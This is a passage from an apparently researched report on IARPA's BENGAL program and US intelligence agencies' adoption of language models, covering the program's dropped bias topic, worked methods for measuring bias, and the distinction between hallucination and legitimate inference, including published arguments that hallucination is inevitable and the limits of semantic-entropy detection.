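- A nonprofit research institution or a "non-traditional" defence contractor takes a significant part. A non-traditional contractor is, roughly, a company that has not recently worked under the government's full cost-accounting rules.
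- All the significant participants from outside government are small businesses or non-traditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

IARPA issued BENGAL's call for proposals 24 days after its Proposers' Day, compared with 112 days for the accelerator. BENGAL's delay came after the deadline, with a wait of almost 23 months before the start of 2026. Simpler agreements are meant to shorten that later stage, but they would not have helped if a change of leadership or topics caused the delay.

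The accelerator's programs put AI to work on particular jobs:

| Program | What IARPA wants |
|---|---|
| ARCADE | An assistant that reads schematics and datasheets and helps engineers design circuits |
| COSMIC | A system that combines commercial satellite data with public location data and answers intelligence questions |
| DECIPHER | Software that detects slang, jargon and coded language and explains what it means in context |
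| LocUS | A way to work out from sound and images where someone filmed a video |
| MOVES | Remote assessment of neurological conditions from video |

At least two of these could run into the failures that BENGAL studies. COSMIC is meant to be "agentic", meaning that it plans and carries out several steps on its own. Anyone who can post false location data publicly could influence its answers, and a mistake in an early step would carry through to the rest. DECIPHER has to define expressions that may be rare in a model's training text, which is when a model is most likely to make up a plausible answer. IARPA promises "rigorous assessment of relevant performance" for accelerator programs. But it released these in April 2026, when BENGAL's teams had been working for a few months at most, so any lessons from BENGAL will have to be added later.

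In July 2026, IARPA announced a website where companies can pitch technology to intelligence agencies in short videos (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*). The marketplace was due to open to companies on August 1. IARPA reviews each submission, and a government customer can deal directly with any company that passes, without further competition. A short video is weak evidence of how well a language model works, because the company can choose the questions and the model's worst failures may appear in only one answer out of a hundred. The marketplace therefore depends heavily on IARPA's review and on any tests the customer runs.

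Miller said he wanted IARPA to be the "front door" for the agencies' technology needs and to use private expertise. Eighteen months earlier, Muller had described IARPA's job as funding what private companies would neglect. An agency can do both, but BENGAL fits Muller's description.

### What the agencies did in the meantime

IARPA originally justified BENGAL by arguing that the weaknesses of language models "prevent safe adoption", as McKinnon put it on a slide in October 2023. Two months later, IARPA used the phrase "unacceptable risks" in the fact sheet. By 2026 it was calling the risks "substantial" on its page, a milder word that leaves room for using the technology before its problems are solved.

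By November 2024, the intelligence community was already using AI to improve analysis and combine large quantities of data, Muller said in the talk where he reported BENGAL's selections. He was speaking of AI in general, which includes older methods such as image recognition, so his remark does not show how many analysts had a chatbot.

CIA director John Ratcliffe gave more detail on the agency's plans at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington at the end of June 2026. According to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, the agency had turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. A new purchasing process was meant to complete most commercial technology deals within six months, and Ratcliffe counted nearly 400 such deals since its launch earlier in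 the year. He wanted to give new tools to "every officer in every position". The deals cover commercial technology of all kinds, and FedScoop did not give a separate figure for language models.

Ratcliffe also described an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise data across the CIA and connect its holdings. This would make a language model much more useful, because a model can retrieve only the reports it has access to. It would also increase what the model could reveal to someone with the right clearance but no need to know. BENGAL's work on sensitive information addresses this risk, but its prototypes were still in development.

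DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quoted Ratcliffe's defence of this pace: "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." He has a point, since an agency that held out for the error-free applications IARPA asked for would never use a language model. But without waiting for perfection, an agency could ask how often a summarising tool invents claims, on what kinds of document, and whether readers catch the mistakes, before giving it to analysts. BENGAL is meant to supply methods for answering these questions.

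The intelligence community's common rules for AI were still unfinished in the summer of 2026. ODNI was working on a policy blueprint and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Executive Gov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology*. It was also moving toward a shared repository of cybersecurity authorisations, which should save time by letting one agency rely on another's approval of a product. These approvals concern whether software is safe to connect to a network, so an approved program could still misquote the reports it summarises.

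The government did begin to build its own tests. In March 2026 the Pentagon, together with ODNI, asked companies for an "evaluation harness" and a set of benchmarks, in an effort called Mystic Depot. A harness is software that gives a model test tasks, then records and scores its answers. Executive Gov reported that the harness should work with any vendor's model and monitor a model's performance over time. It also had to support tests with a human taking part, tests of agentic systems and tests in which someone tries to make the model fail. The government would define the criteria. Companies had until March 24 to respond.

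The benchmarks had to start from a capability that a mission needs, break it into measurable tasks and place those tasks in realistic scenarios. For an analyst's assistant, the capability might be summarising a week of cables, and the tasks might include attributing each claim to the right cable, noticing when two cables contradict each other, and leaving out claims that no cable supports. Companies also had to set baselines with open models, which suit this purpose because an evaluator can keep a copy and rerun it years later, whereas a vendor can change or withdraw a commercial model. The tests were also supposed to show whether a person working with a model does better than either alone. A model that scores well can still make an analyst's work worse if the analyst stops checking its output.

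Mystic Depot covers two gaps in BENGAL's design. It calls for benchmarks that apply across vendors and resist gaming, whereas BENGAL's teams pick their own measures. It also covers secret and top secret work, which BENGAL's ban on classified data rules out. But a test harness only measures. If a model leaks a secret in one test out of fifty, the agency can decide not to use it for that job or accept the risk, but stopping the leak takes research of the kind IARPA is paying for. Executive Gov linked the effort to calls from Pentagon leaders for faster adoption, which gives the office that wants the results a reason to want good ones.

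The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, also took on a testing role. It had an Artificial Intelligence Security Center by November 2024. In August 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was playing a key part in the government's new voluntary program for testing models. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined, so outsiders cannot tell which of the models that agencies buy have gone through the program.

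On the public evidence, the agencies adopted AI before IARPA had finished the research that it had said would make adoption safe. The CIA was buying AI and planning to equip every officer while BENGAL's teams were, at best, finishing their first prototypes. This does not prove that the agencies were careless. They may have run classified tests of their own or limited the models to tasks where mistakes do little damage, and analysts must still follow ODNI's rules on sourcing whatever software they use. The public statements report no harm, but they do show that BENGAL's results could not have informed the decision to go ahead.

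Since the research began, Jay Clayton has succeeded Gabbard. In *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on October 5, 2026, that Clayton would also take charge of the White House's AI policy discussions. BENGAL's prototypes will reach agencies that have already chosen their models and signed contracts for them. These agencies could still fairly easily add a tool that checks a model's answers from outside. A method that alters a model's parameters may require them to change models, which gets harder the longer an agency has relied on the one it has.

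## The bias topic and its removal

IARPA no longer lists bias as a research topic for BENGAL, although the program's name begins with "Bias Effects". In 2023, the program had four research topics, the first of which was "Biases and induction of diverse analytical perspectives". By late February 2026, the program page listed only the other three.

### What IARPA meant by bias

In its October 2023 draft, IARPA asked for ways to detect biases that "might suppress or promote relevant content with the effect of misleading a user". It named cognitive, demographic, ideological, cultural and temporal biases, and ended the list with "etc." It gave no examples, but an analyst's work supplies them easily:

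- *Temporal*: a model treats a minister who resigned last month as still in office, because most of its training text is older than the resignation.
- *Cultural*: it reads a blunt diplomatic note as a threat, because an American diplomat would write that way only as a threat.
- *Ideological*: it reports one side's account of a war as fact and the other's as a claim.
- *Cognitive*: it sticks to the first explanation in the prompt, much as people do.
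- *Demographic*: it rates a man in a surveillance report as dangerous because of his age and ethnic group.

At the October meeting, McKinnon added that he did not mean bias in the statistical sense. He excluded projects on overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data, and underfitting, where it misses real ones.

Most computer scientists who study bias in AI use the word to mean the unfair treatment of groups of people. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers from ten years of work at four leading conferences and publishers. Of these, 151 dealt with gender, 57 with race or ethnicity, 36 with religion and only 25 with nationality, and 155 had no working definition of bias. This literature usually distinguishes allocative harm, when a model helps to deny someone a job or a loan because of who they are, from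 representational harm, when it spreads a demeaning picture of a group.

In both cases the victim is the person whom the model judges or describes, whereas in IARPA's topic it is the reader. A summary of a border clash that relies on one government's press may mislead an analyst about who fired first without demeaning anyone. IARPA used a separate phrase, "toxic outputs", for material such as jokes about a nationality, which demean people but do not mislead the analyst. The two meanings overlap in the surveillance report example, where the same sentence wrongs the man and misinforms the analyst.

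Ghosh and Wilson also point out that "bias" originally meant only a slant, and argue that nobody can remove every slant from a model. IARPA asked for applications without "unwarranted" biases, which allowed for this. An analyst would want a model to have some slants, such as giving more weight to a careful news agency than to a known propaganda outlet.

Ghosh and Wilson's counts suggest that the topic merited public money, because researchers had built many tests of whether a model links nurses with women but far fewer of how it treats countries. However, they searched only computer science venues, so their review would miss work by political scientists.

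### Asking a model for the other side's view

The second half of the topic was about using slanted output to present contrasting views of an event. IARPA's suggestions included asking a model how a particular group or organisation would interpret an event, and staging a dialogue between models with different biases. A team could also study an analyst's exchanges with a model to find the analyst's blind spots, and then have the model argue for the views the analyst had overlooked.

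If a country moves two brigades toward its border, an analyst could ask a model to explain the move from the perspectives of that country's general staff, the neighbour's foreign ministry, and an opposition party at home. The general staff might describe an annual exercise, the neighbour a preparation for attack, and the opposition a show for voters before an election. The analyst could then check which reports fit each explanation.

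Intelligence agencies have long done this with people. In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to build the strongest case against the prevailing view, whether or not that person believes it. In a "Team A/Team B" exercise, two groups argue rival hypotheses. In red-team analysis, people try to reason as a foreign leader would. ODNI's tradecraft standard on alternatives requires a milder form of this practice from every analyst.

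A model has practical advantages as a devil's advocate. It can draft a dissent in a minute, for routine reports as well as major estimates, and it has no career to protect. But colleagues discount a human devil's advocate's argument when they know that person was told to make it, and a model's dissent invites the same reaction, perhaps more strongly.

The model also produces all three readings of the troop movement from the same parameters. If its training text contains little from inside the country, it will base the general staff's view on what foreigners have written about that staff, and the result may be a fluent stereotype. Agreement among the three readings is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two human teams, which may know different languages and sources.

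A team could have tested this directly by asking a model to predict how a foreign ministry would describe events later than the model's training data, then comparing the predictions with the ministry's actual statements. The comparison would show whether the model reproduces the ministry's reasoning or a caricature of it, but only for the ministry's public position, which often differs from its private view.

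### Measuring departure from a reference set

IARPA wanted to quantify bias "objectively" and suggested measuring it "relative to a specific collection of texts". In the simplest version, a tester sorts the texts by the position each one takes, sorts the model's answers in the same way, and compares the share of each position in the two sets.

For example, a tester could collect 200 news reports about an invented clash between countries A and B and note which country fired first according to each one. The tester would then ask the model 100 times to describe the clash and sort the answers.

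| Who fired first | Reference reports | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 60% |
| Country B | 40% | 25% |
| Unclear | 20% | 15% |

If p stands for the shares in the reports and q for the shares in the answers, a common measure of the gap is

D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

which here gives ½ × (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20. The tester would have to change 20 of every 100 answers to make the two columns match. A score of 0 means that they match already, and 1 means that they have nothing in common. Chance produces some gap by itself. A model that drew its answers at random in exactly the proportions of the reports would still score about 0.055 on average over 100 answers, so 0.20 points to a real slant against country A.

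The method measures how far a model's answers are from the 200 reports, so the result depends on who chose them, and the reports can be as slanted as the model. If most came from newspapers in country B, the reference shares might be 70%, 20% and 10%, and the same answers would score only 0.10. A model that repeated country B's official line in the same proportions as its newspapers would score zero.

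Even a perfectly balanced collection doesn't guarantee accuracy. If country A did fire first and good evidence shows it, a model that divides the blame equally misleads its reader. ODNI wants analysts to reach the best-supported judgment, which may be far from an average of the press. The score is more useful for comparisons, such as showing that a new version of a model has moved away from the old one on the same questions.

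### Swapping one detail

The other approach needs no reference set. The tester writes a question, changes one detail that should not matter, and checks whether the answer changes too. The detail may be the country's name, the language of the question, or the side the text attributes a statement to.

Suppose a tester writes 100 short accounts of military incidents, each containing all the facts a reader needs, and asks whether the country's action was aggressive or defensive. Each account has two versions, which are identical except that one names country A and the other names country B.

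| Model's answers to the two versions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Aggressive for both countries | 35 |
| Aggressive only for country A | 27 |
| Aggressive only for country B | 5 |
| Defensive for both | 33 |

The model calls country A aggressive in 62 accounts and country B in 40, a gap of 22 points. The formula for matched results, used above for an invented BENGAL metric, gives a 95% interval of 12 to 32 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

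The model's verdict changed in 32 of the 100 pairs, but some of those changes come from chance variation in its answers. To estimate how many, the tester should also ask the identical question twice. If the answer changes in 8 of 100 pairs without any swap, perhaps a quarter of the 32 changes are random. But random changes go in both directions about equally often, so they would not produce 27 of one kind and 5 of the other.

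The test's results are harder to interpret when it uses real countries. If country A has invaded its neighbours twice in twenty years, a good analyst would also judge its troop movements more harshly. Invented names remove that history, but they also remove whatever the model has learned about actual countries, which is what the tester wanted to examine. Writing all the relevant facts into the account, as in this example, is a compromise.

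Changing the language of the question gives a clearer test. Who fired first does not depend on whether the analyst asks in English or Russian, so two different answers mean that at least one is wrong or incomplete. The tester must still rule out bad translation, since a word neutral in one language may imply blame in another.

A swap test can show that a model is inconsistent, but not which answer is right. It also misses any slant that applies to everyone equally. For example, a model that calls every country's actions aggressive would pass with a gap of zero. A comparison with reference texts might catch that slant, so a careful team would run both tests.

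Both tests need only black-box access, so they fit IARPA's "virus scan" idea better than deleting secrets does, and IARPA kept that topic. IARPA dropped bias for some reason other than the difficulty of building a prototype.

### How the program text changed

IARPA's BENGAL fact sheet, revised on December 19, 2023, and its program page from early 2026 are similar enough to compare line by line.

| Passage | December 2023 | Early 2026 |
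|---|---|---|
| What the program studies | "biases, threats and vulnerabilities" | "threats and vulnerabilities" |
| What is wrong with the models | They have vulnerabilities and enable malicious behaviour | They have vulnerabilities |
| What applications must do | Avoid unwarranted biases and toxic outputs, preserve attribution, be free of errors | Preserve attribution, be free of errors, protect sensitive information, work despite poisoned or corrupted inputs |
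| Topics | Bias and perspectives, hallucination, sensitive information, poisoned sources | Hallucination, sensitive information, poisoned sources |
| Name | Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations | The same |

IARPA left the three surviving topics almost unchanged. It corrected one error, "a sources", but kept the title "Working resiliently to improve poisoned sources", which reads as if the goal were to improve poisoned sources. The new clauses contain two misspellings, "safegaurd" and "poisined", so whoever added them probably typed them by hand and had no copy editor.

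In 2026 each of the three remaining topics has a matching requirement for applications. In 2023 the topics on secrecy and poisoned sources had none. IARPA seems to have rewritten the requirements to fit the shorter list of topics. The same edit removed toxic output, which no 2023 topic had covered.

The word "biased" remains in IARPA's goal of extracting reliable information from "biased or incomplete sources". There it describes slanted documents that a model reads, whereas the removed topic also covered slant that a model adds when working from sound documents.

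IARPA publishes no dates for these edits. Hansen still listed four topics after Muller's talk on November 7, 2024, but probably took the list from IARPA's published description, as with the start date. Muller's own words are better evidence that bias was still a topic. With the winners already chosen, he said that IARPA was looking at "what do bias effects look like" and how they get into AI models, though he may have been explaining the program's name.

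IARPA therefore most likely made the edit between November 2024 and late February 2026. If it changed the topics when it changed the start year from "2024" to "2026", the edit probably dates from the second half of 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, after the program had slipped by more than a year. But it could have made the two changes separately.

IARPA's invitation to the Proposers' Day still contained the clause on unwarranted biases in June 2025, as did its December 2023 article in May 2026. Agencies rarely rewrite dated announcements, so neither page helps to date the edit. However, the pages show that IARPA did not try to erase the subject from its website.

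### The 2025 policy on ideological bias

Federal policy on bias in AI changed during the same period. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful and accurate, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

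The order mainly targets "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which Trump called one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies. His examples include an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. He also counts incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" into AI as DEI.

Much of this agrees with what IARPA wanted. The truth-seeking principle resembles ODNI's rules for analysts, and a model that pushes an ideology on its reader has the sort of bias that IARPA described. The request for contrasting perspectives also fits, because an analyst who asks for a foreign ministry's view has prompted the judgment. But Trump was concerned with slants that developers add on purpose and named one ideology, while IARPA also wanted to find accidental slants and named no ideology.

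The order applies to buying models and does not mention research programs. Trump also told the White House budget office to make exceptions as appropriate for national security systems, a legal category that covers systems used for intelligence activities. The office's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. It also excludes developing general methods for testing AI, as opposed to tests for a particular agency's application.

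If anything, the guidance asks for more measurement of bias. At a minimum, agencies must obtain a vendor's usage policy, a summary document on the model, user resources and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. Vought's example is pairs of prompts on political topics, which is the swap method. He adds that agencies will sometimes need benchmarks across several languages. A BENGAL prototype that ran such tests on any vendor's model would have helped the officials who have to check the answers.

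Agencies have begun to apply the guidance. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026), which owns BENGAL's test laboratory, Los Alamos, issued instructions for including both principles in new solicitations and orders for language models. IARPA had already removed its bias topic by then.

Congress also addressed the question for the intelligence agencies in the 2026 intelligence authorisation, a division of its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to the government, the authorisation requires the agencies to evaluate all their AI systems for safety, fairness, transparency and trustworthiness, and forbids them to direct vendors to alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint. An agency that must evaluate fairness needs some way to measure it, so this law gave IARPA no reason to stop work on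 bias.

### Why IARPA may have removed the topic

IARPA has given no reason for the removal. One plausible explanation is that it funded no project on bias. According to its page, performers will focus on "one or more of the topic domains below", and IARPA would have little reason to keep a topic nobody was working on. This would also explain why the new requirements match the remaining topics, and why IARPA left the program's name and old articles unchanged, since it would have been updating a description rather than avoiding the word "bias".

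The bias topic probably did not lack proposals, since about half the entries on the IARPA partner list offered expertise in bias. But the list does not show who went on to submit a proposal or how good it was. Muller's remark is some evidence against a lack of proposals, because IARPA already knew who had won when he described bias effects as something it was studying. The work descriptions in the five contracts would largely settle the question, especially if compared with the proposals IARPA selected in 2024. If none of those proposals dealt with bias, the topic lapsed for lack of a winning proposal. If one did and the contract omits it, someone removed the topic later.

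The change in federal policy may also explain the removal. The lost topic had "biases" and "diverse" in its title and demographic bias in its description, in a year when the White House was attacking DEI. An official could have cut it to avoid trouble without being ordered to. The removal of "toxic outputs" fits this explanation, though it fits a tidy-up equally well. However, nothing in the order or the guidance required the cut, and an official worried about the word "bias" would have had good reason to start with the program's name, which contains it. An instruction from ODNI, or similar deletions on other IARPA pages at about the same time, would favor this explanation. A copy of the page from before July 23, 2025, with only three topics would rule out the order as the cause, but not the change of administration that January.

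IARPA may also have only changed the wording and still funds work on bias under another heading. Somebody clearly edited the page, even in details as small as a stray article. But copy-editing does not usually remove a research topic, and the remaining descriptions leave little room for bias. They do still cover slanted sources, and a team working on hallucination might count a one-sided summary as "misleading" output. A paper that acknowledges BENGAL's support and measures slants in a model's own answers would be good evidence for this explanation.

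The lack of a funded bias project explains the most details with the fewest assumptions, but all the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Politics could still have played a role, because IARPA could have selected a bias project and then dropped it during the long wait after Muller's talk.

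## Telling hallucination from legitimate inference

Now that bias has been removed, hallucination is the first topic on IARPA's list. In BENGAL, a hallucination is output that is ungrounded, incorrect or misleading, and output is grounded if an identifiable source supports it. Developers can already reduce hallucination by restricting a model to what a trusted document states, for example by making it answer in quotations. In its October 2023 draft, IARPA called such limits "over-restrictive" because good inferences often go beyond the documents. Drawing those inferences is part of an analyst's job, and Directive 203 lets analysts include judgments but tells them to keep these separate from evidence.

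IARPA has since lowered its goal slightly. The draft asked for tools that catch hallucinations "while maximizing and inducing correct and plausible inferences". On its current page, IARPA asks only that the tools do as little damage as possible to a model's ability to infer. A filter that leaves good inferences alone would meet the current goal but not the earlier one, which called for a model that draws more of them.

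### Two reports and three answers

Suppose an analyst gives a model two invented reports and asks what is known about the regiment they mention.

- *Report 1.* On 3 March the 14th Engineer Regiment left its barracks at Dorva by rail with its pontoon bridges.
- *Report 2.* On 5 March a railway worker at Selin, a town on the border river, saw soldiers unloading sections of a pontoon bridge.

The model might give any of these answers:

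| Answer | What it is | Do the reports entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| The 14th Engineer Regiment left Dorva by rail on 3 March. | A near-quotation | Yes |
| The regiment has probably moved to Selin. | A sound inference | No, and they don't contradict it |
| Colonel Havrin, who commands the regiment, chose Selin on 1 March. | An invention | No, and they don't contradict it |

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Many hallucination detection tools test for entailment. Klu (2026), a software vendor, describes the usual method, in which a smaller model trained on a large set of paired texts labels each statement as entailed by the source, contradicted by it, or neutral. The tool accepts the entailed statements and flags the rest.

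The tool labels both the inference about Selin and the invented colonel as neutral. Other regiments own pontoon bridges, so both reports could be true while the 14th is somewhere else, and neither report rules out a Colonel Havrin. The tool flags both sentences on its usual setting and passes both if the analyst tells it to flag only contradictions, so no setting separates the inference from the invention. The fact checker that Noblis presented to IARPA in 2023 sorted assertions in the same way and would have the same problem.

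The two sentences differ in how far the reports change their probability. Suppose the regiment could have gone to any of ten railheads along the river, all equally likely, so that Selin starts at 10%. If the regiment is at Selin, there is a 50% chance that somebody reports seeing its bridges. If it is elsewhere, there is a 2% chance that another unit happens to unload some there. Once the second report arrives, the probability that the regiment is at Selin is

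(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.050 / 0.068 ≈ 0.74.

On ODNI's scale, this is "likely" or "probable", so the model's "probably" is fair. The reports support the name Havrin for the colonel no more than any other name, and a name picked without evidence is almost certainly wrong.

The difficulty is that neither report contains the 2%. If the army is holding exercises and bridges pass through Selin every week, the figure might be 10%, and the result drops to 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36, which ODNI calls "unlikely". The same sentence is then a bad inference from the same two reports. Judging it requires some knowledge of the army, the railway and the season. A language model that supplies this knowledge computes it from the same parameters that produced the colonel.

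Whether a claim is grounded in a source is also a separate question from whether it is true. Havrin may command the regiment, because the name may have appeared in the model's training text, but an analyst could not use the name without a source. A faithful quotation of the railway worker can be false if the worker lied.

### Which definition of hallucination to use

How a team defines hallucination determines how its tool will treat the Selin sentence. Dilek Hakkani-Tur of CEDAR, the BENGAL project that Columbia leads, told Adams that hallucinations fall into two classes, "factual" ones that contradict knowledge about the world and "faithfulness" ones that contradict what the conversation has conveyed. The invented colonel contradicts nothing in the reports, so under these definitions a tool could catch him only by looking outside the reports.

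The definition in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) comes closer to the analysts' rules. It defines a hallucination as a statement made without qualifying language that an expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. "The regiment is at Selin" would count because nobody has verified it, but "the regiment has probably moved to Selin" would not, because it is hedged. The definition's weakness is that it also excludes "the commander is probably Colonel Havrin". Hedges are useful only if the model attaches them to the right sentences and makes them stronger where the evidence is thinner.

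In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) object that most evaluations treat support as yes-or-no. They want a taxonomy of the ways a source can support an answer, designed around what the reader needs in order to understand the answer. For an analyst, the labels could be as simple as "quoted from report 1", "inferred from reports 1 and 2" and "general knowledge, no source". A tool would then flag the Selin sentence only if the model had labelled it as a quotation.

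An analyst could have the model list its premises and then check each one. For the Selin inference, the list would include "the dates fit", "the equipment matches" and "few units own such bridges". The list helps only if a person or a program checks it against the sources, because a model can invent premises too. Norman and colleagues describe models that gave voters the wrong dates for early voting. When users told a model to describe the clicks that led from an official website to the date, it produced a path through pages that did not exist.

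Models also tend to infer too much. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models with people on tasks where the evidence can suggest a false connection. On a task about communities, all seven showed a stronger illusion than people did at all three settings for output randomness. On a similar task about investments, four of the seven did so at every setting. Five of the seven also consistently rated causal links between ambiguous events higher than people did.

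Intelligence analysts see many ambiguous events. A warehouse fire, a cancelled visit and a diplomat's sudden flight home may be unrelated, but a model that links them will produce a fluent account of a plot. This makes IARPA's original wish to "induce" more inferences look riskier. A BENGAL team that measures only invented facts would miss this fault, since every fact in the account can be correct and properly sourced.

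### Whether hallucination is inevitable

IARPA invited theoretical work on this question, and the best-known argument comes from the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. Their paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) considers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from a rule the way they can work out 17 + 25.

Suppose a model's training text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new birthday statements of this kind would be about people whose birthday the text never gave. Statisticians call this a Good–Turing estimate. A model that imitates its training text well will state birthdays for such people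 at about the same rate, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. So about 20% of its birthday statements will be false, even if the training text contained no errors.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extended the argument beyond arbitrary facts by linking hallucination to a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Suppose there are V true statements on a subject and E plausible false ones. A tester makes a mixture, half of it true statements in the proportions of the training text and half of it false statements picked evenly from all E. The tester then sorts the mixture with the model's help, calling a statement true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If c is the share of the mixture that the tester sorts wrongly, and h is the share of the model's own statements that are false,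 then

h ≥ 2c − V/E − δ.

Each sorting mistake corresponds to some hallucination. If the tester accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E. So if the tester accepts a tenth of the E false statements, the model produces those accepted statements more than a tenth of the time.

If the tester rejects a true statement, the model gives it a low probability although the training text contains it. A well-trained model gives all low-probability statements, true or false, about the same total probability as the training text does, and δ is the difference. At most V/E of this total can go to true statements, because there are only V of them and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest must go to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake applies to half of the mixture.

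A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E, the ratio of right to wrong answers, is about 0.003. If δ is 0.01 and the tester sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly, at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0.01 of the model's statements are false, or almost 19%. The accuracy of what a model writes is therefore limited by how well its probabilities separate true statements from false ones.

The argument applies to base models, which have learned to imitate text but have not yet been trained as assistants. It requires δ to be small, which ordinary training tends to achieve. The birthday version also requires that the facts follow no pattern and that the questions resemble the training text. Assuming that this text is free of errors favors the model, since real text contains many.

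A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program doesn't imitate its training text, so δ is large and the formula sets no minimum error rate for it. Hallucination is therefore inevitable for a model that has to produce text like its training text, but not for every system that answers questions.

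Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. They cite OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

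"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t in advance and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. With a 74% chance, it would average 0.74 − 0.26 × 3 = −0.04 points, so it should say "I don't know".

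The Selin inference had a probability of 74%. Under this rule a model should withhold it, although an analyst would want to read it, qualified with "probably". Abstention works well for birthdays, where a guess is worthless, but badly for inferences, which can be valuable when they are far from certain. It could also bring back the over-restriction that IARPA wanted to avoid. A better scheme for analysis would reward a model for stating the right probability, so that it scores highest by saying "74%" when such claims turn out true about 74 times in 100.

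Much of what interests an intelligence agency has appeared in print once or never, so a model that answers from its parameters alone faces the worst case the argument describes. Retrieval helps because the model can copy a rare fact from a report placed in front of it, but it still needs a way to respond when the collection holds no answer. The Cognitive Computation Group at the University of Pennsylvania, a BENGAL prime performer, is one of the groups working on this. It announced a paper comparing ways of prompting a model that answers without documents (CCG, 2026). According to the paper's title, breaking a question into parts does not fix gaps in knowledge but helps models say "I don't know". The announcement does not connect the paper with BENGAL.

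### Asking the same question ten times

To decline to answer when it should, a system needs an estimate of its own reliability, and IARPA's suggestions included new, explainable ways to quantify confidence. The most common approach with black-box access is to ask the same question repeatedly, because a model whose probabilities are spread over several answers will give different ones.

Counting different wordings would be misleading, since "Selin" and "the regiment is in Selin" are the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar dealt with this in 2023 by introducing semantic entropy. The software first groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. It then computes

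H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group, ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose a model answers the question about the regiment ten times. Six answers mean that it is at Selin, three that it is at another railhead, and one that it has returned to its barracks. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would have the highest possible semantic entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30. A tool might flag every answer above some limit, say 0.7, for a person to check, and it would flag this one.

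If the training text often repeated a false story about the regiment and all ten answers repeat it, they form one group with p = 1, and H is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten identical correct answers also give 0. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, so it can't distinguish an error the model repeats consistently from a correct answer.

The measure also penalises some good answers. If a model that ought to be about 70% sure gives one inference seven times and a competing one three times, H is 0.61. A tool that ranks answers by entropy would treat these well-calibrated answers as more suspect than the false story, which has an entropy of 0. Questions with several correct answers cause a similar problem. If half the regiment is at Selin and half at Dorva, a model that names each town five times has an entropy of 0.69, even though both answers are correct.

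Several 2026 papers confirm that the problem with confident errors is general. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested several detection methods on 16 models. Their scores clearly separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that a method with no outside information can only measure how sure a model is.

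*DECK* (2026) classifies hallucinations by whether the model repeats the wrong answer when sampled again and whether it assigns the answer's tokens a high probability. Repeated sampling misses every wrong answer that the model repeats. Checking token probabilities, which requires deeper access to the model, misses every wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability. Neither method catches errors with both properties, which the paper calls "entrenched". A second model that judges the facts can in principle catch them, as long as it has the facts right.

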